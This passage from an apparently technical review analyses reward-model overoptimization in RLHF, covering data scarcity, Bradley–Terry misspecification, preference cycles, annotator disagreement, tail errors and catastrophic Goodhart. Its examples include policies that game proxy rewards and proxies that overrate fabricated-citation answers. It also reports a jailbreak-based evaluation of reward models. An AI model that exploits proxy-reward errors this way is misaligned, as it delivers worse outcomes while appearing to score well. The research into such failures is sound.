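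More data would help. Zhu and colleagues cite a standard theorem that, for a fixed distribution of comparisons, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the number of labels grows. But no dataset size is large enough for every problem. For any size above 500 and any chosen gap, they construct a three-response problem in which the fitted model's expected loss exceeds the true model's by at least that gap, with probability at least 9%. The construction makes comparisons with the third response rarer as the dataset grows, so the expected number of them stays at one.

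Zhu and colleagues conclude that the root cause of overoptimization is training with the usual loss on unbalanced data. Their remedy keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and gradually replaces the hard labels with the model's own predictions. The example proves that estimation error can produce the curve, but an example with three responses is not enough to show that this error is the root cause. A neural reward model shares its parameters across responses, so one label will rarely send a score to infinity.

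### Adding comparisons while keeping the formula

If estimation error contributes to the fall in larger models, adding comparisons should reduce the fall even when the formula and the network stay the same. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the proxy at 12 million parameters and varying the number of comparisons in its dataset. With more comparisons, the optimized policies reached higher gold scores and overoptimized less, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

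Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need many fewer comparisons than small ones to reach the threshold, but Gao and colleagues note that this result contradicted some of their other internal findings and might be an artifact of the setup.

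Repeating the same comparisons helped less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The gold score rose substantially with the extra comparisons but did not change with the extra passes. So the small datasets did not fail merely because training on them took fewer steps.

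Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients α and β of their curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy but less regularly with the number of comparisons, and they found no clean law for dataset size. They also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of network size and data had produced that loss, but their results only weakly supported this.

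Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, repeated the test on a simulated robot arm, using labels from a simulated Bradley–Terry teacher and a true reward that is known exactly. They trained small neural networks on pairs of short segments to score the arm's behaviour. The teacher agreed with the true ranking on 86% to 88% of pairs. The arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate, starting from a policy that imitates demonstrations.

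In their best-of-n test, the candidates were noisy copies of the imitation policy's action. Taking one noisy action at each step earned a total reward of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. Using a network trained on 500 comparisons to choose among 16 candidates lowered the rewards to 530 and 375. When the network was trained on 2,000 comparisons, choosing among candidates earned more than taking a single noisy action on both tasks at every n they tried.

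They also tested a planner that samples 256 action sequences and executes their weighted average, with more weight on those the network scores highly. A temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the top scores, much as β does for the tilted policy.

| Task | Comparisons | True reward, gentle search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 500 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer | 2,000 | 899 | 948 |
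| Plate | 500 | 950 | 436 |
| Plate | 2,000 | 977 | 319 |

More labels turned a loss into a gain on the drawer task but not on the plate task, even though the same planner earned 1,139 there under hard search when it used the true reward. Misspecified preferences can't explain the plate result either, because the teacher was the same. More likely, the labelled segments didn't represent the sequences the planner considered. Bakshi and Bose prove a related bound for rewards that are linear in known features, assuming the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In their bound, the number of labels that guarantees a safe search grows in proportion to how much more the planner's options vary than the labelled pairs did.

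These are simulations with small networks, and each figure in the table averages 10 to 20 runs. Still, on the drawer task, with the same teacher, network and planner, adding comparisons reversed the effect of harder search.

### A ceiling on the gain from M comparisons

For a simplified model of the problem, Aouad and colleagues determine the most a developer can achieve with a given number of comparisons.

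Imagine a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Here σ is a number, not the logistic function.) A new prompt makes each response in the pool admissible with probability p, which represents how far comparisons collected for some prompts carry over to others. Whoever assembles the dataset picks M pairs without knowing the rewards or which responses a future prompt will admit. The base policy also chooses without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The optimized policy can use the labels in any way at all, provided its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Its expected gain in gold reward then satisfies

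gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof establishes the two limits separately, beginning with the KL budget. For any quantity f, its average under one policy is at most the KL divergence from a second policy plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under that second policy. Let f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the base policy the choice is independent of the rewards, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Therefore

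t·gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, the value that makes the bound tightest, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about the rest, so picking a response from outside the dataset earns μ on average. The policy can therefore do no better than to find the best admissible response in the dataset every time, or to settle for an average one when all of those are below μ. Call the gain from doing so Z. On average, at most 2pM responses are both admissible and in the dataset. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over those responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E[Z]) is no larger than the average of e^(tZ), so taking logarithms gives

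t·E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2.

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and minimizing over t again gives the second limit.

Neither step depends on how the developer fits the proxy, or even on there being one, so a richer preference model cannot raise the ceiling in this setup. The second step would still work if annotators reported the exact gold reward of every response they saw, because Z is already based on the assumption that the policy finds the best of them. The limit comes from the number of responses that annotators have seen.

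The ceiling rises very slowly with data. If p is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it only from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at 8.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches when n is about 16,000. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting the KL budget near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization with no guaranteed gain.

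They also show that a policy can nearly reach the ceiling. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. With deterministic labels, this gives their complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of admissible responses, as large as the KL budget allows, and returns the best. For large budgets and datasets, its gain approaches σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, this is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2.

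The same formula holds when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, if each response's share of wins determines its rank. The loss from noisy labels provably shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, but the bound is too loose to be useful at realistic dataset sizes. When the label noise is on the same scale as the spread of gold rewards, the proof shows only that the loss at 300,000 comparisons is at most about 30,000 standard deviations, though the true loss is surely far smaller.

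The proof uses the assumption that rewards are normal only to bound the average of e^(t(R − μ)), so any distribution with tails no heavier than a normal one would also work. The assumption that rewards are independent across responses matters much more. It means that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third, whereas a neural reward model is useful because it applies what it has learned to responses no annotator has seen. A real proxy could therefore exceed the ceiling by generalizing well, and in principle a preference model that generalized better than Bradley–Terry could exceed it by more. The theorem shows only that a more expressive model can't extract extra value from the labels when comparisons reveal nothing about other responses.

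The ceiling also predicts a plateau rather than a fall, because the bound on the gain stays level once K passes log(1 + 2pM). To prove that the ceiling is attainable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals each response's expected gold reward given all the labels. Under any policy, the average of this proxy equals the average gold reward, so raising one raises the other and overoptimization cannot occur. In this model, a fall requires a proxy that differs from this expected reward, such as the maximum likelihood fit in the three-response example, which treats a single comparison as conclusive.

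### Testing the ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues then tested how the best achievable gold score grows with the number of comparisons. For each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they sampled 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model and split them into 300 pairs, which the gold model labelled. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one pass over between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

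For every proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They then fitted the peaks with a + b·√(log M), the shape the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy with deterministic labels, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. Tilting the policy instead of using best-of-n gave almost the same results.

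A curve in log M, without the square root, fitted the smallest proxy about equally well, with an R² of 0.990. The two shapes are hard to tell apart over this range of dataset sizes, but paired tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with deterministic labels. Under both curves, the returns to data diminish steeply.

Aouad and colleagues compared deterministic labels with Bradley–Terry ones by relabelling the same pairs, sampling each winner from the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by the gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels. They ran this version only for the two smaller proxies. The table gives R² for the square-root-logarithmic fit under best-of-n.

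| Proxy size | Deterministic labels | Bradley–Terry labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | Not run |

The Bradley–Terry runs are the cleanest test of the formula in a language model, since the labels come from exactly the distribution the training loss assumes. The number of comparisons still limited the peak gold score in much the same way. The fit was slightly looser, which Aouad and colleagues attribute to noise that would need more comparisons to average out. But R² measures only how well the shape fits, so these figures don't show how much the noisy labels reduced the gold reward.

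Each prompt supplies 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers all 1,000. The gains from larger datasets could therefore come from the greater variety of prompts as much as from the number of labels. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions were skewed toward low scores.

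The experiment is weaker evidence about overoptimization itself. All the fits concern the height of the peak, and the theory behind them doesn't predict a decline. Aouad and colleagues plot full best-of-n curves only for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, at four dataset sizes for each kind of label, and they don't quantify any fall after the peak. If a curve is still rising at n = 8,192, its recorded peak is the last point. The results show that scarce comparisons limit how much a policy can gain when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The evidence that scarcity can also make quality fall comes more from the three-response example and the robot experiments.

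### Small proxies and missing cycles

A defender of richer preference models could object that gold-model experiments contain a different kind of misspecification. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, so the proxy may be unable to express the gold reward even when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers make the gold model larger deliberately. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates a real situation in which human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture.

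The objection is partly right. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies overoptimized less on the same data, so network size matters. The proxies in all of this evidence were also smaller than the gold models. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, the 7-billion-parameter proxies in the PPO experiments had just over half, and the 4-billion-parameter proxy that Aouad and colleagues used had about a seventeenth.

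But limited capacity can't explain all overoptimization. Gao and colleagues reduced overoptimization in a 12-million-parameter proxy by adding comparisons, without enlarging the network. Bakshi and Bose did the same on the drawer task. If the network's inability to express the true reward had caused the whole problem, new labels would have made no difference. The three-response example has no capacity limit, because its table of scores can express any reward. Where limited capacity does cause the problem, the remedy is a larger network rather than a different preference model.

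The other objection is harder to answer. Experiments with a scalar gold model can show that overoptimization occurs without cycles or disagreement, but they can't show how much worse those would make it, because the design excludes both. Human preferences might add another source of error that dominates once data are plentiful, and these experiments wouldn't detect it.

More data would also affect such an error differently. When the gold reward is a scalar, a sufficiently large proxy learns the right ranking from enough comparisons of every response, regardless of which policy supplied the responses. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores depend on that policy when the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified. Two developers who sampled responses from different policies could therefore get different proxies, and collecting more labels from the same policies would not remove the difference.

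Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not any gap between the labels and what people want, such as when labellers choose an answer that only appears to meet their goals. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble human judges. If so, a proxy would tend to share the gold model's mistakes, and the measurements would understate the overoptimization that occurs with human judges.

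## What misspecification does when data are unlimited

Theory can cover a case that gold-model experiments leave out, in which labels are unlimited, the network can give each response any score, and no set of scores reproduces the preferences. The only remaining error comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. Whether this error can reduce quality depends mostly on where the compared responses came from.

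### Correct average win rates from a wrong model

Suppose both responses in every comparison are independent draws from a distribution μ. Take one pair, with true win probability p and score gap t. Its expected loss is

−p·log σ(t) − (1 − p)·log σ(−t),

and the slope of this loss in t is σ(t) − p. Raising the score of a response z widens the gap in every pair that contains z, so at the minimum these slopes must average to zero over z's opponents. For every response z that μ can produce,

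Σ_y μ(y)·σ(r(z) − r(y)) = Σ_y μ(y)·P(z beats y).

The right side is z's true average win rate against μ, written w_μ(z), and the left side is the fitted model's prediction of it. Individual predictions can be badly wrong, but for each response the errors cancel across opponents.

The left side is also the same increasing function of r(z) for every response, so a response with a higher true win rate must have a higher score. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses by their true win rate against μ. This holds for any preferences with win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, a condition that keeps the scores finite.

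Munos and colleagues prove the same equation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, reached the ranking result through voting theory. They prove that when all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count. A Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Dividing the total by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives the candidate's average win rate. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to any sampling distribution. They also show that it holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

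A penalty on large scores doesn't necessarily change the ranking of responses. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that with a squared penalty of strength λ, and all pairs equally common, a response's true win rate equals its predicted win rate plus λ·r(z). This sum increases with the score r(z), so the scores still rank responses by their true win rates. But if some responses are much rarer than others, an equal penalty on every response pulls the rare ones' scores harder toward zero and can change the order.

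When μ is the base policy, the fitted reward ranks responses by how often they beat the base policy's own responses. Best-of-n sampling shifts probability toward the top of that ranking as n grows, so the win rate against the base policy cannot fall. Tilting the policy can't lower it either, for the same reason as when only the noise curve is wrong. This holds when preferences form cycles, when annotators disagree, and when judgments depend on the alternative shown.

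In this setting, replacing the Bradley–Terry model with a general preference model would not change which response best-of-n selects at any n. With unlimited data, the general model would learn every win probability exactly, but averaging those probabilities over the base policy's responses gives the same ranking as the Bradley–Terry model. By this measure, misspecification alone is not enough to cause overoptimization.

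### Why the source of the comparisons matters

Munos and colleagues prove that a misspecified model's scores depend on the source of the comparisons. Suppose a model fitted to comparisons from μ gives the wrong probability that y beats y'. Consider a new distribution that halves the probability of every response except y' and gives the freed probability to y'. The win rate of y against this distribution is half its win rate against μ plus half the probability that y beats y'. The old model predicts the first term correctly but the second incorrectly, so its total is wrong. A model fitted to comparisons from the new distribution must get the total right, so its scores must be different.

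The theorem implies that the scores change, but not that the ranking does. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the loss equals a constant plus a weighted sum, over all pairs, of the KL divergence from the true win probabilities to the predicted ones. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears, so a model that can't fit every pair tends to make its largest errors on pairs that annotators seldom see. Those may be the pairs that matter most for the policy.

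### Four responses and a falling win rate

In an example with four responses, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and all three beat D 95% of the time. The base policy mostly produces A and D, but the compared responses come from a distribution μ that mostly produces C.

| Response | Share in base policy | Share in μ | Win rate against base policy | Win rate against μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
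| A | 40% | 10% | 68% | 39% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 56% | 79% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 80% | 59% |
| D | 40% | 20% | 23% | 14% |

For example, B's win rate against μ is 0.1·0.1 + 0.1·0.5 + 0.6·0.9 + 0.2·0.95 = 0.79. By the ranking result, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons from μ ranks the responses B, C, A, D, with scores of about 1.1, 0, −1.1 and −3.1. The model predicts that B beats A 90% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. This error adds little to the loss because only about 3% of the comparisons between different responses are between A and B.

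Best-of-n returns B unless all n draws miss it, which happens with probability 0.9^n. It returns C if the draws miss B but include C, and so on down the order. The win rate against the base policy is therefore

0.56 + 0.24·0.9^n − 0.12·0.8^n − 0.45·0.4^n.

| n | Bradley–Terry fitted on μ, against base policy | The same policy, against μ | Exact preferences, against base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
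| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 32 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Early selection helps because it removes D. After about n = 5, further selection mostly replaces A and C with B, which does worse than either against the base policy. Tilting the policy produces a curve of the same shape, which peaks at about 0.62 near β = 0.9 and falls to 0.57 by β = 3. Meanwhile, the win rate against μ keeps rising, and the proxy estimates it exactly.

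The last column gives the result for a general preference model that knows the true probabilities and compares each candidate with the base policy's responses. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons between the base policy's responses gives the same results because it also ranks the candidates C, A, B, D. This model also has large errors, such as ranking C above B when B beats C 90% of the time. That error doesn't hurt the win rate against the base policy, because the base policy rarely produces B.

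In this example, a developer could prevent the fall either by changing the preference model or by keeping the Bradley–Terry formula and correcting the weights. Multiplying each comparison's loss by π₀(y)·π₀(y')/(μ(y)·μ(y')) makes the data count as though they came from the base policy. Changing the model wouldn't help if opponents were still drawn from μ, because exact win probabilities averaged over μ would also rank the responses B, C, A, D.

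The final win rate of 56% is still better than no optimization, but this result depends on the base policy. If the base policy produced A 60% of the time, B and C 10% each and D 20%, optimizing against the same proxy would lower the win rate to 39%.

### Disagreement without a cycle

This can happen even when preferences don't form a cycle. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a case in which every user follows a Bradley–Terry model with personal scores, but the pooled data don't fit a Bradley–Terry model.

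The following example fits their construction. Each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and a user's log-odds of preferring one response to another are 4.6 times the difference in utility. A user therefore picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 about 1% of the time. Response H has utility 1 for 96% of users, who give 0.22 to F and 0 to G. The other 4% give 1 to G and 0 to H and F. Suppose H makes up 99% of the responses sampled for comparison, and F and G make up 0.5% each.

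F and G both usually lose to H, but G beats H 4.9% of the time and F only 4.6%. Because nearly all their comparisons are with H, the fitted model ranks G above F, even though F beats G in 70% of their direct comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues assume a base policy that splits its responses almost evenly between F and G and almost never produces H. With a KL budget of log 2, about 0.69 nats, the optimizer can't raise H's probability by much, but it can move nearly all the probability to G. The win rate against the base policy falls from 50% to about 40%, and average utility falls from 0.13 to 0.04. If the base policy produced H often, the mistake wouldn't matter much, because optimization would favor H.

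This example also depends on a large mismatch. With these utilities, G ranks above F only if H supplies more than about 98% of the sampled responses. In the four-response example, with comparisons drawn from a blend of μ and the base policy, B would rank first only if μ supplied more than 55% of the responses. Below that share, the win rate would rise at every n.

### How large the misfit is in real votes

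Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measured cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder, which accounted for 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. In simulated votes with no true cycles, sampling noise produced a cyclic share of 2.5% on average, and the share reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

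The votes therefore don't fit a single score per model exactly, but they come close. The best Bradley–Terry fit loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, and Xing estimates that about 0.0013 bits remain after correcting for noise. In the four-response example, the fit to comparisons from μ loses about 0.14 bits, roughly a hundred times the corrected figure. The evidence for cycles also weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. But these votes compare whole models across many prompts, and preferences among responses to a single prompt could be either more or less cyclic.

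A small misfit can still change which response ranks first if the top two are nearly tied. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator. One type scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. If the first two responses are equally common in the data, raising the third's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the top rank from the second response to the first. The top two responses' win rates stay within about 0.1 percentage points of each other, so the reversal hardly affects the win rate, but it lowers the top response's average score from 5 to 4.5.

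They found similar sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four possible answers as responses to rank and estimated scores for three political groups. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed which answer had the highest win rate. They chose this question as an illustration but report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

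Ordinary data collection can shift μ in the same way. Procaccia and colleagues point out that language models often produce near-duplicate answers. Adding paraphrases of one answer to a dataset acts much like raising that answer's share of μ, so it can change the fitted scores of all the other answers. Their remedy keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In a case study with language models as annotators, duplicates affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

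### When responses share features

The ranking result assumes that training can adjust each response's score separately. A neural reward model computes scores from shared features, and its last layer is usually linear in them. If φ(z) is one of those features, the best last layer satisfies only

Σ_z μ(z)·φ(z)·(true win rate of z − predicted win rate of z) = 0.

The errors cancel in feature-weighted averages, but an individual response's win rate can be wrong.

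If every annotator has a consistent ranking and places one response above another, the first response has the higher average win rate, so a model that fits a separate score to each response ranks the two correctly. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can reverse even a unanimous preference when rewards must be linear in fixed features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the construction, in which the two responses have almost identical features. Their scores are nearly equal whatever the weights, so this pair has little influence on the fit, and the other comparisons determine its order. In this example, some linear reward ranks every pair as the majority does, but minimizing the loss doesn't find it.

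That fault comes from the fitting procedure, not from the use of scores. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another way to fit a linear reward, which reverses fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the linear Bradley–Terry model does. How often large networks make such mistakes is a separate question, because they learn their features and have far more of them.

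### When pairs are not independent

If the choice of one response affects which response it is paired with, the fitted model still gets each response's win rate right against the responses it was paired with in the data. But those win rates are no longer comparable, because different responses had different opponents.

This can produce a falling curve even if every compared response comes from the base policy. Suppose A, B, C and D from the earlier example each appear in the data exactly as often as the base policy produces them. 70% of comparisons are between A and D, and 10% each are between A and C, B and C, and B and D. The remaining pairs are so rare that they have almost no effect on the fit. The Bradley–Terry model again ranks the responses B, C, A, D, so best-of-n produces the same rise and fall as before. A general preference model would avoid the fall, provided the rare pairs still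 received enough labels.

A common way of building datasets creates this kind of dependence. Developers draw N responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with the worst or with a random one from the same group. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes this practice for a judge who always follows one true score. The resulting data don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, but as N grows, the learned score gaps approach those of a reward with the correct ranking. The dependence therefore does little harm when a true score exists and N is large, but the result doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

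Conversely, a dataset can fit the formula exactly and measure the wrong thing. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right whenever winners and losers come from two independent sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often the winners' source produces it and how often the losers' source does. A developer can create such a dataset without asking anyone which answer is better, by labeling every answer from a strong model as the winner over one from a weak model.

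### When the goal is average utility

Win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, so a policy can win more comparisons while leaving people worse off on average, even if the reward model was trained on unlimited comparisons of the base policy's own responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information is very valuable to the minority who need the grant.

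A hypothetical example shows how this can produce an overoptimization curve. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and get utility 1 from an answer that omits the grant and 0.9 from one that mentions it. The other 20% get 0.5 and 5, respectively. A garbled answer gives everyone utility 0 and almost always loses comparisons. The base policy gives a garbled answer 50% of the time, an answer that mentions the grant 40% of the time and one that omits it 10% of the time. The answer that omits the grant has the highest win rate, so the reward model ranks it first.

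| n | Win rate against base policy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

A general preference model trained on the same data would produce the same table. Perfect knowledge of every win probability would also produce it, because the answer without the grant beats the other one 80% of the time. A Nash equilibrium policy would also choose the answer without the grant.

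Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method of fitting anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, ranks responses by average utility for every possible group of users. Procaccia and colleagues show that even with two annotators and two responses, the error in estimated average reward can be arbitrarily large. However, Bradley–Terry scores generally rank responses by average utility if the variation between users around each response's average utility is independent and follows the same distribution for every response.

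Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling different goals on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning it was designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness comparisons, 52.4% for one trained on the helpfulness comparisons, and 25.1% for one trained on both.

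They then trained two distributional reward models on the pooled comparisons. When responses were ranked by average score, these models preferred the harmful answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did. Ranking by a very low quantile instead, which penalizes responses that some annotators would strongly dislike, reduced the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. The improvement came from changing the objective, which the richer models made possible. They did not test optimizing a policy against these reward models.

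Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility different methods can lose in the worst case, with unlimited data and users who follow personal Bradley–Terry models. If k is the number that multiplies utility differences, 4.6 in the earlier example, and each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than a fraction 1/D of the best achievable average utility when there are many responses, where

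D = (k/2)·(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)).

For k = 4.6, D is 2.34. A Nash policy achieves this guarantee with or without a KL limit. For ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting with independent pairs and no KL limit, the proven upper bound on the loss factor is weaker, at D², or about 5.5. With a KL limit, its worst-case loss factor grows exponentially with k, and is unbounded when pairs are not independent.

The exponential result requires a mismatch between μ and the base policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad Bradley–Terry fitting can be under a KL limit when they are the same. The win-rate guarantee doesn't settle this, because average utility can fall as the win rate rises.

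### When annotators overlook differences

Win rates can also mislead when every user wants the same thing but some differences are hard to see. In an example from Xing, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily notice the gap between the second and third responses but struggle to distinguish the first from either of the others. At one setting, the first beats each of the others 60% of the time, while the second beats the third 88% of the time. Most annotators prefer the better response in every pair, yet the second response has the highest average win rate, at 59% compared with 57% for the first.

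If the base policy produces all three equally often, best-of-n raises the average true reward from 1 to 1.22 at n = 2 and n = 3. As n grows further, best-of-n selects the second response more often, so the average declines toward 1 even though the win rate against the base policy keeps rising. This happens even when the win probabilities are known exactly, as long as the policy maximizes its win rate against the base policy. A Nash policy would choose the first response, because it beats both of the others.

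Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate true reward from how closely annotators looked or from their default habits. The Nash policy succeeds here because most annotators prefer the better response. If an attractive flaw led most of them to prefer the worse one, a more exact preference model would reproduce that mistake.

### When the opponent is stronger than the base policy

The guarantee also does not cover other opponents. If the reward model in the four-response example learns from the base policy's own responses, best-of-n moves toward C and the win rate against the base policy climbs to 80%. Against an opponent that always gives B, the win rate starts at 44% for the base policy itself (n = 1), rises to 60% at n = 3 and falls to 13% by n = 32.

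If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, this couldn't happen, because a higher-scored response would do better against every opponent. When preferences form a cycle, an exact general preference model has the same problem if it compares candidates only with the base policy's responses. The Nash policy, which gives A, B and C each a third of the time, avoids the fall and wins 50% against the opponent that always gives B. Its win rate against the base policy is 68%, compared with 80% for the policy that always gives C.

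Collecting new comparisons after each round of training doesn't remove the cycle either. With heavy optimization, a policy that gives A almost every time moves to C, then to B and then back to A. Three rounds of training therefore produce no overall improvement, even though each new policy beats the previous one nearly 90% of the time.

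## Tail errors and distribution shift

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. That figure barely reflects errors on the rare, high-scoring responses that optimization selects.

### A rare class of overrated responses

Suppose the gold quality of the base policy's responses follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy adds an independent standard normal error. The proxy then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Its scores have a variance of 2, half of it due to quality, so responses with a proxy score of s have an average gold quality of s/2. Let m_n be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The response with the highest proxy score out of n has an average proxy score of √2·m_n and an average gold quality of m_n/√2, compared with m_n for a perfect proxy. The error therefore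 reduces the gain by a factor of √2 at every n, but average gold quality still rises as n grows.

Now let one response in a thousand belong to a class that annotators never compared, such as answers padded with invented citations. The proxy scores this class above everything else, but its gold value is −2. Best-of-n returns a member of the class whenever it draws one, so the expected gold quality is

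0.999^n·m_n/√2 − 2·(1 − 0.999^n).

| n | No rare class | Rare class | Rare class, all other comparisons judged perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

Gold quality peaks at about 1.43 near n = 70. At n = 1,000, the draws include at least one bad response 63% of the time. Yet these bad responses lower the proxy's accuracy on random pairs only from 75% to 74.85%. With 10,000 test pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.43 percentage points, about three times that drop.

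A general preference model can fail in the same way if its training data also lacks the rare class and it wrongly predicts that responses in that class beat any other. It then gives them the highest win rate against the base policy, and best-of-n returns them as often as it does with the Bradley–Terry proxy. If the two models also shared their other errors, their curves would be identical. The last column assumes that the general model predicts every other comparison correctly. Gold quality then climbs higher but still collapses. A Nash policy with no KL penalty would always return a response from the rare class. Replacing the single score with a general preference model helps here only if that model happens to generalize better to responses outside its training data.

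Tilting the policy does worse than best-of-n in this example because tilting depends on the size of the scores. If the Bradley–Terry proxy gives the rare class a score of 8, average gold quality peaks at only 0.41, when β is about 0.55, and falls to −0.57 by β = 1.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty should keep the policy near the responses on which the proxy is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty succeeds depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. The paper treats the proxy score as gold quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), and light-tailed otherwise.

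When proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Raising the share of responses that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% would increase the average score by 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the share that score above a million to one in 100,000 would also add 15 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, e^(−t), raising either share to the same level would require a divergence of about 10 nats and add only about 10 points.

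Such a policy behaves like the base policy nearly all the time, so if gold quality is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that these policies exist, but training might not find them. For a penalty of fixed strength, no best policy exists, because Z in the tilted-policy formula is infinite. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case gold quality might grow too.

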